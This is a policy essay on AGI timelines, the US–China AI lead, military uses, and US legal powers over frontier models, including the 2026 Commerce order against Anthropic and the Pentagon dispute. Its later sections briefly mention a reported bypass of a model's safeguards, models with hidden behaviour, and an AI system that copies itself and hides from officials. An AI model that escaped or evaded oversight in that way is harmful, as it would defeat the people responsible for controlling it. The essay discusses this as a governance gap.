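Two recent forecasts of AGI look far apart, mainly because they are about different things. On 25 November 2026, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to the news site Digg. Legg uses the term to mean, roughly, a system that can do the mental tasks a typical person can.

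*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports much later dates. The institute asked a panel when AI would beat professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting events, said 2047.

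The two forecasts are compatible because the panel's milestone is much harder to reach. An AI could match a typical person at typical mental tasks and still do worse than the best lawyers or architects, and falling short in one occupation would be enough to delay the panel's date. The panel also answered in April and May, before the AI advances of the summer and autumn. On the other hand, Legg works for a company trying to build AGI.

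Automating AI research matters more for a military advantage than matching either a typical person or the best experts in every field. AI could take over AI research before it matched the best accountants, because research companies have strong reasons to automate their own work first. It could also match a typical person at most things and still be poor at research. Sam Altman has said that OpenAI expects to have an automated AI researcher by 2028. That prediction is more relevant here, though it is about his own company's product.

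### Would the leading country pull further ahead?

If AI speeds up research everywhere, rivals may keep pace with the leader. The United States would pull ahead only if it gained more from the acceleration than China did, and the main reason to expect this is its much larger supply of AI chips.

#### The gap in computing power

Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centres. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images and public documents to estimate that Horinger has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028.

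Comparing two sites could exaggerate the national gap, because China can spread its chips over many sites. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) tracked more than 1,000 Chinese facilities and found over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, against 56 gigawatts in the United States by the end of 2026. On this measure, the American lead is only about 2.3 to one. But gigawatts measure electricity, and Huawei's chips do less computing per unit of electricity than Nvidia's, so the lead in AI computing is probably larger.

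Chinese chipmaking is improving but remains far behind. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. It expects Nvidia's lead in computing per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly three times to nine over the same period. Multiplying the two figures for 2028 gives a gap of about 99 times in total computing output. This gap doesn't show how far apart the two countries are, because Nvidia sells to customers around the world.

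China also has other sources of computing power:

- Chinese companies rent foreign chips over the internet. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts this year's rented capacity at the equivalent of a million Nvidia H100 chips and forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027. A US licensing rule that took effect on 19 November may reduce that.
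- The United States could sell China better chips. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million Nvidia H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.
- China is building power plants very quickly, which could help it narrow the gap, according to Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*. Plentiful electricity lets a country make up for inefficient chips by running more of them, if it can make enough.

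The American lead in chips therefore depends partly on American policy. The lead is large today, but a single decision about exports could remove much of it.

#### The gap between models

The gap between the models themselves is much smaller. On Arena, people compare two AI answers and vote for the better one. Anthropic's best model had a rating of 1,503 there in March 2026, compared with 1,449 for Alibaba's and 1,424 for DeepSeek's, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Under the standard rating formula, a 54-point lead means that voters would prefer Anthropic's answer to Alibaba's about 58% of the time.

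The same report compares closed models with open-weight models, which anyone can download and many of which are Chinese. The best closed model led the best open-weight one by 3.3% in March, up from 0.5% in August 2024. These percentages do not measure how long the open models would need to catch up.

For that, analysts can use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. The best score on it has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so they can convert a gap into months:

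months = 12 × gap in points ÷ points gained per year

Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 when Anthropic released it on 9 November, five points above the previous record. At the average rate of 14 points a year, that lead was worth about four months of progress. But eight days later, on 17 November, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it.

The calculation also changes with the speed of progress. If a follower gained 28 points a year, it would cover five points in about two months. But if AI doubled only the leader's pace, while a follower five points behind continued at 14 points a year, the follower would be 19 points behind after a year, or about 16 months at its own pace. If automated research mainly helped the leader, the index should start to show a similar widening of the gap.

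AI has not yet given the United States or China a sudden and lasting advantage over the other. In January 2026, Epoch estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were still some months behind in December. But companies do not release their strongest models, and Mowshowitz argues that the acceleration in AI progress becomes clear only when those models are included. The American lead could therefore be longer than the gap between released models.

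A higher index score also does not necessarily mean more useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that Epoch's staff do. None, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

#### Whether a few months matter

A four-month lead could matter a great deal in hacking. A country that found thousands of serious software flaws before its rivals could fix its own systems and break into theirs, and it would keep some of that access after they caught up. The lead would matter much less for warships, which take years to build no matter who designs them.

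A four-month lead would also matter more if progress compounded, because each month's gains would help the leader gain more the next month. At a steady pace, the follower would reach the same point four months later.

Even if two countries had the same model, the one with more computing power could run more copies of it. With ten times the computing power, it could run ten times as many AI engineers. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argued that China would probably match American models that year, but that the United States would keep an advantage in total computing power.

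To determine whether this link holds, analysts would need quarterly scores for the best American and Chinese models, including unreleased ones. If China stayed four to 14 months behind while AI took over more of the leading laboratories' research, the leader would not be pulling further ahead. A gap that grew for four or five quarters in a row would be strong evidence that it was.

### Would a lead in AI become military power?

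#### What earlier technologies suggest

In *Engines of Power* (2023), the political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe compared AI with electricity, another technology with many uses, which changed communications, ships, factories and weapons over many decades. They found that electricity's military effects were broad but gradual because each use needed further inventions and a strong industrial base. They expect AI to favour countries that can spread it through their whole economy and armed forces.

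Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) makes a related argument about economic power, based on case studies of three industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States did more to spread new machine tools through its industries, helped by a large supply of mechanical engineers. The United States became the leading economy. If AI follows this pattern, the first country to build AGI could still fall behind the one that uses it better.

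Michael Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) explains why some innovations spread faster than others. Armed forces need money to adopt an innovation, and they may also have to reorganise. Horowitz tested the theory on aircraft carriers, nuclear weapons, battle fleets and suicide terrorism. Britain had the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but by the Second World War the American and Japanese navies were better at fighting with carriers. Nuclear weapons were extremely expensive, but they required less reorganisation from a country that already had bombers.

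This suggests that how quickly a weapon produced by AGI would give a country an advantage depends on how much its military would have to change to use it. If an air force could load the weapon onto existing aircraft, or a hacking unit could run it on existing computers, the advantage might come quickly. If an army would have to retrain its officers and replace its supply system, the advantage would probably take years.

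Historical comparisons are limited because there are only a few cases, and in all of them people had to learn how to use the new tool. AGI could do some of that learning itself, which would weaken the argument that institutions adapt slowly.

#### What RAND has examined

*An AI Revolution in Military Affairs?* (2025), by Zachary Burdette and colleagues at RAND, analyses how AI could change four contests that shape warfare: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, central against local command, and cyber attack against cyber defence. This approach is useful because a general improvement in AI can help both sides of a contest. For example, it could help one side pick out a missile launcher in satellite images and help the other coordinate hundreds of decoys.

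The study relies on reasoning about how such contests work and did not test AI-equipped forces against each other. It can therefore suggest which way AI might shift a contest, but it cannot show whether a six-month lead would win a war.

Another RAND paper from 2025, *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, by Barry Pavel and colleagues, describes eight possible futures, which differ partly in how centralised the development of AGI is and in who gains power from it. The United States comes out ahead in only some of them. The scenarios are meant to help officials think through their choices and have no probabilities attached, so including one in which AGI brings dominance is not evidence that this would happen.

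War games have a similar problem, because their designers have to decide in advance what AGI can do. If the rules let it disable an air-defence network, a player's success in doing so is not evidence that a real AGI could. The games can still show how officials might react to news of a Chinese breakthrough, which is valuable for planning.

#### Nuclear retaliation

A country that could not stop a nuclear counterattack would struggle to coerce a nuclear rival, however good its AI was. Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence might make such a counterattack impossible, but Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani doubted it in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, an August 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article. An attacker would have to find nearly every weapon at about the same time, and the defender could respond with decoys, better hiding places or more missiles.

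A country with hundreds of nuclear warheads could retaliate even if a first strike destroyed almost all of them. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that China had at least 600 in early 2025. An attack that destroyed 99% of them would leave at least six, each of which could destroy much of a city. An American president would need to be almost certain of success before ordering such an attack, and no amount of simulation could fully rehearse it.

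AI might still bring a large advantage below the nuclear level, for example in spying, sanctions or a conventional war over Taiwan. It might also create danger by making leaders wrongly believe they could win a nuclear war.

Realistic military exercises could partly settle whether a lead in AI would give a country a decisive military advantage. Two equal forces, given the same time to train, would fight repeatedly, one using the newest AI models and the other using models a year older. If the side with newer models won only slightly more often, a lead of a few months would not be decisive in that kind of war. A navy could also test whether new models consistently helped it find its own hidden submarines. The results would probably be secret, but governments could use them to decide how much to fear a rival's lead.

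### Could rivals copy or sabotage it in time?

Rivals have copied AI breakthroughs quickly so far. OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and did not publish the full method. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model with open weights, in January 2025, about four months later. Once competitors knew that the approach worked, they had a good idea of what to try.

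A laboratory that kept its best model secret would give rivals fewer clues, which might slow copying, especially if AI found methods that were hard for people to guess. But employees change jobs, companies want to sell their products, and spies can steal a method or a finished model. Secrecy would also have to last until the country turned its lead into weapons, which could take years.

The early nuclear age is the best-known case of a temporary monopoly. The United States used atomic bombs in August 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949, helped by spies who had passed on the American design. During those four years, the United States could not simply impose its will. The Soviet Union, still without nuclear weapons, blockaded West Berlin in 1948.

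One reason is that the United States had only about 50 atomic bombs at the time. A monopoly on a weapon's design is worth much less without the means to build the weapon in quantity. AGI could be different because a company can copy software almost instantly, but the number of copies it can run still depends on its chips.

Sabotage could also shorten a lead. The problems of detection and escalation that critics of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction have raised apply here too, but they matter less than they do for deterrence. A rival does not need a clear red line to delay a project by six months, and many estimates put the entire American lead at six months.

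A long lead would be more plausible if competitors with plenty of computing power failed for two or three years to reproduce an important unpublished advance that they knew existed. A government could also test security by hiring expert teams to try to steal a model from a leading laboratory, or to spoil one of its training runs without being noticed. Repeated failures would make a long lead more plausible, but if the teams succeeded, the government should assume that a foreign intelligence service could do the same.

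## Do existing legal powers already cover AGI?

American officials could already use several laws against a dangerous AI system, whether or not anyone calls it AGI. Congress wrote most of them for other purposes, such as controlling arms sales and supplying the armed forces. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used one of these laws to take two of the world's strongest models offline within hours. These powers work best when a company offers a model to customers, and are much weaker when a company keeps a model to itself or the government builds its own.

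### What each power allows

Export controls let the Commerce Department require a licence before anyone sends sensitive goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The department can also immediately impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it a private "is informed" letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most of these decisions from public consultation and from the law that people normally use to challenge federal agencies in court. But export controls do not stop an American company from building a dangerous system or selling it to other Americans.

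The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies fill government orders first, and the DX rating that the USCC wanted for AI equipment comes from this act. Officials can also use it to demand information from industry, and Biden's 2023 order used this power to require developers to report large training runs. In theory, a president could reserve scarce computing power for the military and leave less for a private project. But the act is meant to supply the armed forces, and it includes no general power to ban a product because it is dangerous. Most of the act also expires unless Congress renews it.

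Emergency economic powers let the president block dealings with foreigners after declaring an emergency over a threat from abroad. The president could use them to cut off a Chinese laboratory, but not to regulate a purely American project. The statute granting these powers exempts "informational materials", such as books and films, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that a model's answers arguably qualify.

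As a customer, the government can choose its AI suppliers and write safety terms into their contracts. The Pentagon can also exclude a supplier if it believes an adversary could use the supplier's products to sabotage military systems. A company that loses this business can still sell to everyone else.

Existing secrecy laws leave much private research uncovered. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government order someone who applies for a patent to keep the invention secret, but AI companies can avoid this by not patenting their best methods. Classification covers information that the government owns, produces or controls, including work by its contractors. The main exception is nuclear weapons design, which the Atomic Energy Act makes secret as soon as it is conceived, even by a private researcher. AI has no equivalent law, and if Congress passed one, it would raise free-speech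 problems. In 1979 the government won a temporary court order blocking a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case after others published similar information.

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, is the only one of these instruments that deals directly with machines acting on their own. The 2023 version requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve many weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, once before development and again before use. The directive does not ban any type of weapon, and the Deputy Secretary can waive the reviews if the military need is urgent. It also excludes cyber tools and does not require these reviews for software that only advises a commander. An AGI that planned a whole campaign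 might therefore never need this approval.

### The June 2026 withdrawal of Anthropic's models

Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department on 12 June, three days after it launched Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter required the company to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

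The government and Anthropic disagree about the reason. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's account, which came from David Sacks. He said a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could help someone build a cyberweapon. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused.

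Anthropic described a much smaller problem. It said a tester had essentially asked the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and the model had found a few minor, known ones. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. Tech Policy Press' article on the export precedent mentions another possible motive, a fear that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. That account rests on one source, and Anthropic says the government never raised the matter.

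Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision came from the government's own evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reported. Outsiders cannot judge who was right without seeing that evaluation.

#### Whether using a model counts as an export

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. The letter applied to foreigners from every country, though it relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users from a short list of countries, including Russia and China. It also cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology.

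A company that sent a copy of a model's weights abroad would clearly be exporting something, but someone who uses Claude online receives only its answers, not its weights. Harvard Law Review calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat online access as releasing the model's technology, since Commerce has traditionally classed cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The government's best reply is that a rival with access could imitate the model through distillation. But people can also reverse-engineer an ordinary program's source code, and the rules do not treat sharing such a program with a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

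Rozenshtein finds the authority more plausible. Some answers might be controlled technology, for example if they contained information needed to build a cyberweapon. That would justify blocking those answers, but banning all foreign use makes sense only if the company's filters cannot catch them. He also notes that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, because the existing rules had not traditionally covered it.

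On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Commerce for its evidence and legal reasoning. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, they also asked whether other models had the same abilities and whether the department had skipped a required review by other agencies. Kessler later said that "is informed" letters did not need that review. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, but the government lifted it a week later, so a judge may never decide whether the department's legal reasoning was sound.

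#### How the models came back

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had made "significant progress" and allowed a limited return of Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The first users were a small group of American cybersecurity firms. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says both models returned the next day, 19 days after they became unavailable.

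In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for its current and future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed, DW reported. The government therefore gained some influence over Anthropic's unreleased models without a new law.

The order shut the models down completely only because Anthropic could not check nationality. A company able to do so could have kept serving Americans, including American criminals. If developers now build nationality checks to protect themselves from another shutdown, the same kind of order will be less effective at stopping a model in an emergency.

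### Licensing in practice

OpenAI was the next company to wait for government approval. On 26 June, it limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request. Sam Altman called the restriction "bad news" for everyone else. Twelve days later, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these events amount to a licensing system. The administration now influences the standards a model must meet, who can use it early and when the public gets it. The center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary in name only, because every developer saw what happened to Anthropic. Commentators on the right have made the same argument. The Foundation for American Innovation's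 *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the result an involuntary "licensing/preapproval regime".

The best evidence for this view comes from the government. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next laboratory come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October Lawfare article, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, is suing for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

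The comparison with licensing fits the leading companies fairly well, but releasing a model without approval is not an offence in itself, and both known delays lasted less than three weeks. Companies may also cooperate out of self-interest as well as fear. Just Security points out that self-interest often leads businesses to join voluntary schemes. A normal licensing law would give companies less formal freedom than they have now, but its published standards and appeals process would better protect them from unfair treatment by officials.

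### The request to pause cryptography research

The government has also tried to influence research outside any product. During the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. The New York Times reported in early December that the NSA wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to confine any further research to a small team that coordinated with the agency.

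OpenAI and Anthropic replied in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies saw no immediate threat and said the newer standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, were unaffected. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to their models, but they did not announce a pause. It is unclear whether any company stopped the work.

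Public accounts do not name a law behind the request, and officials would have struggled to find one that applied. The Invention Secrecy Act would not have helped, because the companies had no need to apply for patents. The government also does not own their research. Export controls could limit what the companies told foreign colleagues about code-breaking tools, but they generally do not cover openly published research.

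The NSA had a similar problem in the 1970s, when university researchers began publishing good work on encryption. In 1978 the government put a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, and withdrew it after protests. A few years later, the agency and a group of academics agreed on a system for researchers to voluntarily send it their papers before publication. Voluntary cooperation is easier now in that only a few companies have the most capable models, but it is riskier to depend on because those companies compete and one might decide to continue alone.

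VandeHei also writes that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", and compares this to a secret regulatory regime. He names no models beyond the known cases and does not say who told him. If he is right, the state already controls releases much more tightly than is publicly known.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began when the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to Semafor's *A US judge blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic*. The restriction on weapons was stricter than the Pentagon's own policy, Directive 3000.09, which permits autonomous weapons that pass review. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reportedly threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make the company comply.

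On 27 February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Hegseth also ordered military contractors to end all commercial activity with it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026). That order could have hurt Anthropic far more than losing a contract, since many large American companies do some work for the Pentagon.

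Anthropic sued in two courts and got different results. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the designation in March and ruled in August that it was unlawful. She wrote that invoking national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics" (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). She noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which made little sense if it feared sabotage.

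The other case, in the federal appeals court in Washington, concerns a different rule that the Pentagon used against Anthropic. In April the judges declined to pause the designation, although they thought the company would probably suffer some irreparable harm (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026)). The case was still pending when Lin ruled in August. On 3 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" (Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* (2026)). He may have meant the designation that the Washington court had left in place.

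Anthropic has won the main ruling but may still lose the Pentagon's business. Lin did not require the Pentagon to use Anthropic's models, and MeriTalk reported that the department had completed about two-thirds of its move to other suppliers by June.

Government lawyers also told Lin that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot check them as it would check hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The concern is reasonable, since testers cannot yet rule out hidden behaviour in a model. But the argument could apply to any AI company, so if opacity alone made a supplier dangerous, the Pentagon could exclude whichever developer it liked.

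### Whether this discretion is a strength

In all three disputes, officials acted without first deciding whether a model was AGI. They were responding to a model's ability to help hackers, a mathematical discovery and a disagreement over contract terms. Supporters of existing law can fairly say that the government does not need a definition of AGI to respond to a dangerous system.

Speed is the main advantage of the current approach, as the June order showed. Secrecy can also be justified for encryption flaws and for the government's hacking tests. Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation meant more national security. VandeHei, despite his comparison with a secret regime, calls the handling of the encryption problem "smart, proactive thinking".

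The government has given the public few reasons for its decisions. The most detailed public examination came in the Pentagon case, where a judge tested the evidence and found retaliation. That finding does not prove that the June order was also retaliation, but nobody outside the government can rule it out, and Hegseth celebrated the order while his department was still fighting Anthropic in court. Conner warns that a president could use the same discretion to delay a company while favouring a competitor in which his family had invested, or to give only one political party early access to a new model.

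Sudden orders can also hurt American companies abroad. William Reinsch, a former export-control official, writes in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict controls on products such as night-vision equipment and satellites encouraged other countries to develop their own. Foreign customers who lost a model overnight have good reason to keep a second supplier. Reinsch thinks that controlling too little is also dangerous, and that there may be no right answer.

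Rozenshtein concludes that Congress should set standards and a process if the government is going to switch models on and off. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants it to use a "transparent, fair, clear" process based on technical facts. Conner would give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, with compulsory disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the decision.

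Such a law could still let officials act the same day. Congress could require them to give the company written reasons within a week, and have the order expire after a month unless a judge extended it. The judge could review classified evidence in private, as judges already do in surveillance cases. The duty to give reasons would also remain useful as the technology changed. The argument for flexibility supports giving the government an emergency power, but it is a much weaker argument for exempting that power from review.

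### Gaps in the existing powers

| Situation | Most useful existing power | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A company offers a model online | Export-control letter | Covers only foreign users, on a disputed legal basis |
| A company publishes a model's weights | Export controls before publication | Little effect afterwards |
| A company uses a model only internally | Demands for information; limits on foreign staff | American staff can carry on |
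| A system copies itself to other computers | Court warrants to search for and remove the copies | Officials have to find them first |
| The government builds the system | Internal policy and Congress's control of spending | No routine outside testing |

Published weights are difficult to restrict because the developer no longer controls them and anyone with a copy can make more. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work at the right points. American law also does little about weights that a foreign company publishes. Even a new statute could face legal challenges. Thorlin (2026) finds in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate. Vagle (2026) notes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that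 it is still unclear whether weights count as speech, and recommends including free-speech protections in any licensing law in case they do.

Models that companies use only internally, for example to automate AI research, are a more serious gap for AGI. The EU's AI Act has the same gap. Export rules could stop a company's foreign employees from handling the weights, but that would disrupt the work without making the system safer. The Defense Production Act could force the company to report what it was doing, but neither law clearly lets officials make it stop. After the summer's containment failures, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, called for compulsory incident reports, more visibility into internal use and a defined government response, arguing that voluntary reports had "proven insufficient".

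If an AI system had already escaped, officials could adapt methods they use against hackers. In 2021 the FBI obtained a warrant to delete malicious code from hundreds of American computers without first asking their owners. The FBI knew exactly what to look for, though, and the code did not actively hide or move. A capable AI system might do both, and an American warrant would not cover computers abroad.

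A system the government built for itself would face the fewest outside checks. Export licensing is designed mainly for private companies, and Directive 3000.09 would apply only if the Pentagon put the system in a weapon. Congress could refuse to fund the system, and its armed services and intelligence committees could ask to see it, but their staff could not easily test it. VandeHei describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the people and skills to test the leading models. If the NSA built one, no other agency would be equally qualified to check it.
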